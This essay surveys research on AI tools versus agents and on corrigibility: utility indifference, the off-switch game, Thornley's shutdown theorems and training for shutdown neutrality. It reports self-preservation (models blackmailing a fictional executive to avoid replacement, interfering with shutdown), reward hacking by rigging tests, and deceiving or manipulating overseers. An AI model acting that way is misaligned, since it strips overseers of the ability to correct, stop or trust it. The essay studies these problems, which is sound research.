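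Drexler has a partial answer. He accepts that the need for fast reactions will push traders and armies to hand tactical control to AI. But he argues that people have little reason to give up strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and they can evaluate the advice. In the example above, someone who sets the task and checks one job in twenty adds an average of half a minute per job. The work still gets done 60 times faster than at the start, although nobody checks the other nineteen jobs.

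Gwern offers a short proof of the claim about intelligence. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. Tarsney's argument for staying switched on has the same form, since a machine that is on can usually stay idle. Gwern's proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it compares only how well each system does its task, not how often the agent does something else that its owner didn't want.

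Gwern also counts many things as actions. Some are choices inside the computation, such as which part of a text to concentrate on or how long to think. These choices make systems more intelligent, but deciding to reread a page doesn't put a program in competition with anyone. Others involve the outside world, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help design experiments by estimating what each would reveal, and people can then run them. That would be slower, though nobody yet knows by how much.

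### Advice that changes the world

An AI that only tells people what to do can change the world almost as much as one that acts itself. Gwern points out that Google Maps is useful only because drivers follow its directions, and that following them changes the traffic.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by two routes. Each route consists of a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 minutes in all.

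A map program then shows everybody a lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Using both narrow roads is now quicker for any single driver, so all 4,000 do it. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85, so nobody does. The program gave each driver correct advice, but everyone's journey became 15 minutes longer because they all followed it. This is known as Braess's paradox.

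By the definitions used here, the delay is an accident, since the map program gained nothing from it. Advice becomes a means of competing when the developer rewards the system for what happens after people hear it. For example, a city might ask an AI for a plan that would save $10 million if the council adopted it. An honest presentation has a 30 percent chance of persuading the council, and a misleading one 90 percent. If the developer scores the AI on the money actually saved, the honest presentation scores 3 million on average and the misleading one 9 million, so training will favour deception. If the developer scores it on what the plan would save if adopted, both presentations score 10 million, and the AI gains nothing by misleading the council.

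Drexler recommends this kind of scoring. But nobody observes what a rejected plan would have saved, so the developer has to estimate it. Drexler also warns that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", because customers may prefer one that flatters them.

### From an answer to an agent

An ordinary language model can go from answering a question to working on its own without any change to the model. Suppose the owner of an online shop pays $900 a month for its servers and wants to pay less.

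1. The owner asks a model for ideas, reads the ten that it suggests and closes the window.
2. The owner asks for the exact commands, checks them and types them in.
3. The owner installs a short program that passes the model's commands to the shop's computers and sends back the results. It asks for permission each time.
4. After approving forty harmless commands in a row, the owner turns off the permission requests.
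5. The owner gives the model a task instead of a question: get the bill below $500 and keep it there. The program now calls the model again after every result and supplies notes from earlier rounds.
6. The owner goes on holiday for a week and lets the model start other copies of itself to help.

The model is plainly a tool when the owner types in the commands. It is still a tool, but barely, when the program asks for permission, because after many requests the owner has probably stopped reading them. Turning off the requests lets the system act without approval, but it still acts on one question at a time. It becomes an agent when it is given a goal and a program that keeps it running until it succeeds.

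Obstacles also begin to matter once the owner sets the model a task. If the hosting company cancels the password after the first conversation, the model's ten ideas are still as good. If it cancels the password after the owner has set the task, the bill may go up again, and finding another password would help the model keep it down. Deleting the backups, which cost $150 a month, would help too, but the owner would lose something they wanted. Whether the model would do either depends on its motives and inhibitions, but it had no opportunity to do so when it was only listing suggestions.

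In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the model already had intelligence, the program added affordances and the task added a goal. They acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They propose that another copy of the system check the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They also say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties, which is sensible, since someone who wanted an agent could try to remove the check.

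A collection of Drexler's services could become an agent, depending on how people connect them. One service might plan, another write code and another buy computing time, while a scheduler started a new round whenever the bill rose. Each service would finish in seconds and have no goal beyond its own round, but the scheduler and the shared notes would carry the same aim from one round to the next. Drexler rightly says that a system of services needn't behave like a single agent, particularly if the providers compete with one another. But he grants that organisations can be drawn towards instrumental goals, and he wants more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in systems of services.

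### What developers built

Developers have mostly chosen to build agents. By late 2026, AI systems were working alone and in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. After that summer's incidents with escaped agents, Yoshua Bengio wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* to explain the misbehaviour. He regards autonomous agents as the central threat from AI, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

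Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect that advanced AI would normally take the form of tools, and Gwern was largely right about what people would want. Drexler underestimated the appeal of general agents, but he did say that people would want systems that plan and act. A coding agent that finishes a bounded job and stops is also close to what he meant by a service.

None of this refutes the claim that tools are possible. Map programs and translators still work, and nobody has shown that a very intelligent predictor must have goals. The weak design claim requires only that a very intelligent system without goals be possible. But the market's preference for agents is a reason to doubt that tools alone will keep people safe, because one developer's careful predictor doesn't stop another developer's agent unless somebody uses the predictor to guard against that agent.

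Karnofsky foresaw that people might choose agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so wouldn't bother with a theory of safe agents either, so the solution was to stop people from launching unsafe ones. But many developers who do care about safety have built agents, and they need some way to control those agents, such as designing them not to resist being switched off.

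Bengio and colleagues hope that good tools would make it easier for countries to agree on limits, since the countries would have less to give up. To keep a capable model a tool, limits on the model would also have to cover who can run it and what they connect it to, because anyone who can run it can write the shop owner's program in an afternoon.

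## Whether an agent can be built to accept being switched off

An agent can't do its job once it is switched off, which gives it a reason to resist. Designers have therefore looked for goals that remove this reason, and Boudry thinks they are easy to find. In his essay for Human Progress, he proposes giving an AI only conditional, time-limited goals, which apply "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions". He would also set the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming. He would drop Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, because he thinks an AI should be indifferent to shutdown by authorised people.

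### A clause against resistance

Time limits help up to a point. An agent whose task ends at five o'clock gains nothing by staying on until six, but it still has a reason to stop someone from unplugging it at four.

The condition "only while you are running" could mean two things. The agent might earn a point for every hour it runs, in which case it gains by running longer. Or it might try to do well in whatever hours it gets, without caring how many there are. Only the second agent has no motive to keep itself running, but it is much harder to specify.

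The clause about resistance has a simpler problem, which is that an agent caught resisting does no worse than one that shuts down. Suppose the agent gets 0 if it shuts down, 0 if it is caught resisting, and 10 if it resists unnoticed. If its chance of going unnoticed is *q*, resisting is worth 10*q* on average, which is more than 0 whenever *q* is. Even if that chance is one in a thousand, the agent does slightly better on average by resisting.

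A heavier penalty would deter more agents. If the penalty for getting caught were 100, resisting would be worth 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*), and the agent would comply unless its chance of going unnoticed was above 91 percent. But a more capable agent is better at going unnoticed, so the penalty becomes less effective as the agent improves.

Boudry could reply that the clause should be part of the agent's own goal, so that the agent puts no value on anything it achieves by resisting, whether or not anyone finds out. Resisting and complying would then both be worth 0 to the agent, and a small bonus for complying would make it prefer to comply. This version is better, but it requires a definition of resistance. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that an agent is resisting if it delays its shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it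 does so by satisfying the user. Telling the two apart depends on what people want, which is complicated.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception gives an agent that still wants to stay on a reason to search for unusual ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread. They would rather design an agent that never has a reason to resist being switched off.

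### Paying the agent to be indifferent

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown without resistance. Soares and colleagues also require that it not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

They study a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one set of values for normal operation and another for when somebody presses the button, and the difficulty is combining them. In the table's invented example, the agent can work openly, deceive the programmers so that they leave the button alone, or provoke them into pressing it. The last three columns show the average value of each action under three ways of valuing shutdown.

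| Action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 8 | 50% | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Deceive | 7 | 10% | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Provoke | 6 | 90% | 0.6 | 18.6 | 6 |

An agent does best by deceiving its programmers into leaving it on if shutdown is worth too little to it, and by provoking them into switching it off if shutdown is worth too much. If the agent expects staying on to be worth 8, making shutdown worth exactly 8 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it won the lottery, staying on would be worth more than 8, and it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

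The "compensation" column uses an idea from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined somebody sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Such an AI would have a reason to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. His solution was to make it indifferent to the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes action *a* and then has to shut down receives an adjustment of

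*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*].

Here *U*ₙ is the value of normal operation and *U*ₛ the value of shutting down. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. Each action is then worth the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent will not give up even a tiny amount of value to change the chance of a press. If somebody does press it, the agent still shuts down properly, because the adjustment is already fixed and the agent can only gain by increasing *U*ₛ.

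This solves the problem in the table, but Soares and colleagues found two serious faults. The first concerns machines the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to control cranes on a building site, and making the cranes obey the shutdown button would take an extra minute. The agent won't spend that minute, however much damage a runaway crane could do, because the compensation would offset the damage in its calculations. As a result, people could switch off the agent but not the cranes.

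The second fault is that the agent ignores every case in which the button is pressed. Say it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, and since the agent counts only those cases, it would expect 10. So it builds the arm, even though pressing the button can't change how the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press it.

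Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent that is operating cranes. If it stops at once, a load may fall on somebody, but if it makes everything safe first, part of it may have to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) accept an incentive that Soares and colleagues wanted to remove, the AI's incentive to get itself shut down. They would make shutdown the AI's final goal, so that it would do useful work in order to be shut down. If such an AI escaped people's control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, which would also warn them of what it could do. An obvious objection is that the AI might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson don't think this is very serious, but the arrangement produces work only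 if people refuse to press the button until the work is done, and that refusal would give the AI a reason to threaten them.

### A machine that isn't sure what people want

An agent might also leave its off switch alone because it expects the person who controls it to know something useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which a robot wants to give a human what she wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

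Suppose a robot gardener believes there is a 0.6 probability that its owner would like an old hedge cut down, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. Cutting the hedge without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks and she knows what she wants, she either says yes or switches it off, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving her in control of the switch is therefore worth 4 more than cutting the hedge without asking.

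Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot never does worse by asking the human first than by acting without asking or switching itself off. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the usual argument for getting free information before making a decision. The robot needs no separate rule against resisting, because it can infer from the human pressing the off button that it was about to make a mistake.

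The result weakens when the owner can err. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10 percent, asking is worth 5, still much better than the 2 the robot gets by ignoring her. At 40 percent the two are equal, and above that the robot does better by ignoring her.

The result also weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If the probability that its owner wants the hedge gone is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, cutting it down at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. The robot therefore defers to her only when *e*, her chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − *p*, its own chance of being wrong.

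| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the bottom row, an owner who is right 19 times out of 20 is no longer worth asking. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

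They also work out a more realistic case, in which the human mostly errs when little is at stake and the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action when its value to her rises slightly, so it is high for a human who chooses well. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random, as a lightning strike might. The first is what it gains because her choices carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error,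 and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what its owner wants. A robot gardener with no idea what its owner likes won't know what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it easier to switch off but less useful. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents.

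Besides errors and overconfidence, unshared information can give a robot a reason to bypass people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the AI each have information that the other lacks. An AI may then be right to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. For instance, an AI might have read test results showing that a repair is worth 10, while its owner, who hasn't seen them, reasonably expects the repair to do damage. Acting is worth 10, but asking is worth 0 because the owner would refuse. Sharing the results would solve this if the owner had time to understand them.

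The robot in all these games already has the right final goal, which is to give people what they want. If it is sure what they want and is correct, ignoring the switch does its owner no harm. But people want an off switch mainly for a machine that is sure and wrong, and such a machine learns nothing from their attempt to switch it off. Soares and colleagues had already described an example in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and assume that they can correct it by complaining. The agent is uncertain only about whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because their objections don't help it work out which drug is more satisfying.

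### Thornley's three theorems

The failures so far involve particular designs, and in *The Shutdown Problem* Thornley asks how general the difficulty is. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He supposes the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and proves three theorems about which it will choose.

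The first theorem is that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens when somebody does. The theorem depends on conditions that an agent might not meet. One is that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available.

The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either a short life or a long one. If it valued the two exactly equally, any small improvement to the long life would make it prefer that one. This is the same problem as setting the value of shutdown at exactly 8.

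The third is that a patient agent will give up reward now to influence the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose an agent earns a point at every step, and somebody will switch it off at step five unless it acts now to prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the points from step five onwards are worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the agent would give up almost that much to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up about 95. At 0.5 it would give up only 0.06, but an agent that impatient would be useless for running a company. Thornley therefore sees a trade-off between an agent's patience and the ability to switch it off.

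Each of these theorems applies only to agents that meet its conditions, which limits the support they seem to give the inevitability claim. Thornley uses them to search for a solution, since an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), thinks that ordinary agents may already behave acceptably. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but once he tells it to drop one, it prefers to drop it, and does. Similarly, an agent could prefer to stay on until people ask it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares about interfering with the shutdown button only for the effects of doing so. An agent with any respect for people's wishes would also care about the interference itself, at least after a request.

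A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and estimates a 0.1 percent chance that continuing will cause one. Continuing is then worth about 9. If people urgently ask it to stop, and the agent raises its estimate to 5 percent, continuing is worth about −40, so it shuts down willingly.

Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. His dog is disobedient too, but "he will not eat me". This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that advanced agents will resist. But the example works only because the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. An agent that cared only about paperclips might infer from a request to switch off that people were alarmed, and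 act faster. The dispute is therefore about how likely training is to produce an agent with so little concern for people.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal is meant for cases where training has gone wrong. He regards full alignment as the first line of defence and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the second. Both depend on complicated human preferences, so training may fail to instil either. As a third line, he wants a condition simple enough to instil even in an agent with bad goals.

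The condition is that the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. An agent that wants paperclips and meets this condition will always choose a five-day life with 100 paperclips over a five-day life with 90, but it will choose at random between five days with 90 paperclips and ten days with a million.

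Having no preference between the two lives is different from valuing them equally. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they valued pistachio and mint equally, adding chips would make them prefer the mint. Preferences with gaps like this are called *incomplete*, and they break a condition on which the theorems about the button depend. Thornley admits that his own lack of preference has limits, since he would prefer pistachio to mint with raisins, but the agent's would have none.

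In the real world, an agent can rarely choose how long it will live, but it can change the odds. Thornley proves that his condition, combined with some others, makes the agent ignore those odds. An ordinary agent weights the value of each possible length of life by its probability, whereas Thornley's agent adds up the values without weighting them.

Suppose the paperclip agent will either be switched off tonight or run until Friday. If it only works, it makes 10 paperclips by tonight or 100 by Friday, and there is a 50 percent chance that people switch it off tonight. If it also jams the switch, it makes 9 or 99, and the chance falls to 1 percent. An ordinary agent weights each output by its probability. Working is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 and jamming the switch is worth 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99, or about 98, so it jams the switch. Thornley's agent adds the outputs without weighting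 them. It compares 10 + 100 = 110 with 9 + 99 = 108, so it leaves the switch alone and works.

This is the harder version of Boudry's "only while you are running". The agent does as well as it can with each amount of time it might have, and won't give anything up to change that amount. It still cares what happens if people switch it off early, which avoids one fault of Armstrong's design. But it could still build a second machine that resisted shutdown, if it lost nothing by doing so. Thornley also doesn't claim to cover everything that Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent.

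One worry is that such an agent would fill in the gaps in its preferences, because otherwise it could lose money through a series of trades, as Omohundro's traveller did. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

### Training results

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train agents that accept being switched off. The agent plays the same small game many times. Each time it chooses between a short and a long run, and it earns less for a length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

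The reward for a coin worth *c* is λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*. Here *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of run lengths available, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. If it collects the most it can in the third run, it earns a total reward of 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 for a long run, or 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11 for a short one.

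In an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers scored each agent's *neutrality*, which is 0 if it always chooses the same run length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two, and its *usefulness*, the share it collects of the coins available in a run of the length it chose. On 200 grids not used in training, ordinarily trained agents scored 0 for neutrality and between 0.64 and 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 or slightly higher for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. The researchers hadn't expected the gain in usefulness, and suspect that choosing run lengths at random keeps the agents from memorising the training grids.

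They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In 1,000 new scenarios, the model without this training pressed the delay button every time. The trained model pressed it 436 times, and it always took the best coin for the game length it had chosen.

The test closest to real shutdown had 100 scenarios in which the model could influence a human overseer, which gave a higher expected reward but reduced the overseer's control. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time and the specially trained one 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but an agent that ignored the odds of shutdown, as Thornley's theory requires, would never have done so, because leaving the overseer alone gave a higher reward for each length of run. A rate of 47 percent looks more like random choice. The model may have learned to choose at random between labelled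 options without learning to leave its overseer alone. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested whether learning to choose at random leads an agent to leave its overseer alone, and they list this as future work, along with larger agents and more realistic tasks.

Thorstad also objects that such agents give up too much for safety, because running for longer is often worthwhile. In one of the written games, a short run reaches a coin worth 2 and a long run reaches a coin worth 4. An agent that always takes the long run collects 4, while a neutral agent, which takes each run half the time, averages 3. If the far coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501 and still get a perfect score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by "useful". Thornley expects neutral agents to give up less outside such games. He compares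 his agent to a person who is certain they can't affect when they die, but who could still work hard. Nobody has yet tested this in an agent doing real work.

### Corrigibility as company policy

Companies have begun to write corrigibility into their rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It also bars them from pursuing unauthorised objectives, avoiding oversight, and behaving differently when they detect an evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according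 to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft held a nine-week public consultation and was still drafting the code in late November.

Such a code is useful even without a method for meeting its requirements, because engineers can aim for them and outsiders can hold the company to them. Suleyman also wants the leading developers to tell third parties how capable their models are, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief*. He has since said of AI in general that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Soares and colleagues similarly wrote in 2015 that failing to make an agent corrigible seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project".

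A ban on resisting shutdown also needs a definition, which Boudry's clause lacked. A model that guards a bank's network should presumably resist a burglar who tries to turn it off, so the rule must specify who has the authority to do so. It must also distinguish arguing for finishing a task from manipulating the person who can shut the model down.

If Microsoft settled all this and a model then accepted shutdown in each of 1,000 tests, the company could be 95 percent confident that the model refuses less than about 0.3 percent of the time, provided that real situations are like the tests. That condition would fail if the model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. The draft forbids such behaviour, but evaluations are a poor way to check whether a model obeys that rule.

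Microsoft also has to train the model to follow the rule, and then judge from tests whether it will still obey when it could resist successfully.

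## Whether training produces the design that was intended

Training a model to follow a rule, such as Microsoft's ban on resisting shutdown, means adjusting its parameters until it does well on whatever the developer measures. The design claim assumes that this produces roughly the system the developer meant to build. If it often doesn't, people trying to build helpful machines could end up with ones that compete with them.

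### Rewards and lessons that miss the aim

If a developer rewards the wrong thing, a model can learn to earn its reward in a way the developer never intended, which is called *reward hacking*. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1 point when its program passes an automatic test and 0 when it doesn't. The agent can solve the problem honestly or rig the test. If rigging works 95 percent of the time, and inspectors catch a fraction *d* of the successful attempts and score them 0, rigging earns 0.95 × (1 − *d*) on average. Training favours rigging whenever that is more than honest work earns.

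| Task | Honest work succeeds | Rigging pays unless inspectors catch |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% of the time | more than 5% |
| Hard | 20% of the time | more than 79% |
| Impossible | never | every case |

If inspectors caught only one attempt to cheat in ten, training would keep the agent honest on easy tasks but teach it to cheat on hard ones. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still slip through as tasks become more complex and models more capable.

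A model can also learn the wrong lesson even when the reward is correct. The agent in CoinRun earned its reward for reaching the coin, as its trainers intended, but learned to run to the end of the level. Language models can learn much broader lessons. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes recommended that AIs enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the resulting model wrote the same kind of code but showed no such hostility. The first model seems to have learned to act like the sort of assistant that would slip flaws into somebody's program, as well as how to write them.

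Similar effects occur when developers try to instil good values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the final stage of training. Two models with identical final training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used. Developers therefore can't infer a model's values from the behaviour they rewarded, but they can use such documents to influence those values.

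### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think the mismatch will be large. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that researchers find it hard to predict or shape the final goals of AIs built with current methods. The book has a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

Their main example is natural selection, which "trained" human ancestors only to leave descendants. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex, which used to serve that end. Once they were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without leading to more descendants. Similarly, an AI trained to help people might acquire desires that merely went along with helping during training. If it became far more capable, it might find ways to satisfy those desires that didn't involve people.

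The example shows that a long process of selection for one thing can produce minds that want something else, and that the difference may stay hidden until their abilities grow. It is less useful for predicting what developers will achieve because they, unlike natural selection, can to some extent foresee problems, read a system's reasoning and retrain it. Dog breeders, who also selected with a purpose in mind, mostly got the temperaments they wanted.

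Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers correct only the faults they find, and that a very capable system might hide some. This is a serious worry, but their conclusion then depends on how often training fails to produce the intended design, how often developers notice, and whether their corrections still work in new situations. There is now some evidence on all three.

### Blackmail at an invented company

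Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval.

In the main version, Alex's instructions were to promote American interests. Alex then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him, usually across 100 runs.

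| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12 percent. In a related experiment, models often disobeyed direct orders not to behave in such ways.

The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail, so these figures don't estimate how often AI systems blackmail people in practice. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, nobody could reach the rest of the board in time, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. When the models had an ethical way to pursue their goals, they tended to choose it. Anthropic knew of no case of this kind in real use when it published the results.

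In other versions of the experiment, no model misbehaved when Alex faced neither a conflict of goals nor replacement, but either one was enough to make some models misbehave. The result with a conflict of goals fits instrumental convergence well, because Alex had a goal that blackmail would help it achieve.

The models' goals don't explain well why some of them resisted replacement in this experiment. In the version where replacement was the only threat, the researchers gave Alex no special goal and described its successor as a better model with the same priorities. An agent that cared only about the work would have had little reason to resist, just as Bostrom's AI has little reason to protect one copy of itself when another will carry on. The models that resisted may have acquired some attachment to staying in place, or they may have been imitating the threatened AIs of science fiction,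 though nobody had asked for either.

### A shutdown notice and conflicting orders

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test in 2025. While a model worked through easy maths problems on a computer, it received a notice that the computer would soon shut down. Palisade had asked it to allow this. OpenAI's o3 still interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and a related model, codex-mini, did so in 12. The models interfered more often when Palisade left out the request.

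In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the test and doubted that the models were trying to survive. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nobody had told them which mattered more. When the researchers told them that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. On this reading, o3 interfered because it put finishing the problems ahead of allowing the shutdown.

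This explains the original result well, but it doesn't cover everything Palisade found later. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade tried clearer instructions and newer models. Some models still interfered with shutdown, in the worst case 97 percent of the time. Oddly, they were less likely to obey when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions.

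Even the innocent explanation means that training failed, though less seriously. People who give an agent conflicting orders will usually want the order to stop to take priority, and they won't always remember to say so. A model that puts finishing the job first by default has learned something close to the opposite of corrigibility, even if it has no drive to preserve itself.

### The role-play objection

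In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, gives a more elaborate version of Boudry's interpretation of these experiments as role-play. They call language models "plot extenders", meaning that a model continues a story in the direction its opening suggests. A person whose plan starts to look absurd can ask whether it is worth pursuing, but on their view a language model can't. They therefore think that the blackmail shows the limits of AI's intelligence, and that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory, because an AI with truly general intelligence would see that nobody meant it to follow a ruinous plan.

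The alleged contradiction resembles Thorstad's "wise fool", and it disappears once we separate understanding what people want from caring about it. A con artist, for example, can understand what a victim wants without caring whether the victim gets it.

The idea that models extend plots is more promising, and researchers at Anthropic have found evidence for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it would expect an AI in one to behave. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and it seems to have partly left behind the character its safety training had given it. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The model then misbehaved less in the tests,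 even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

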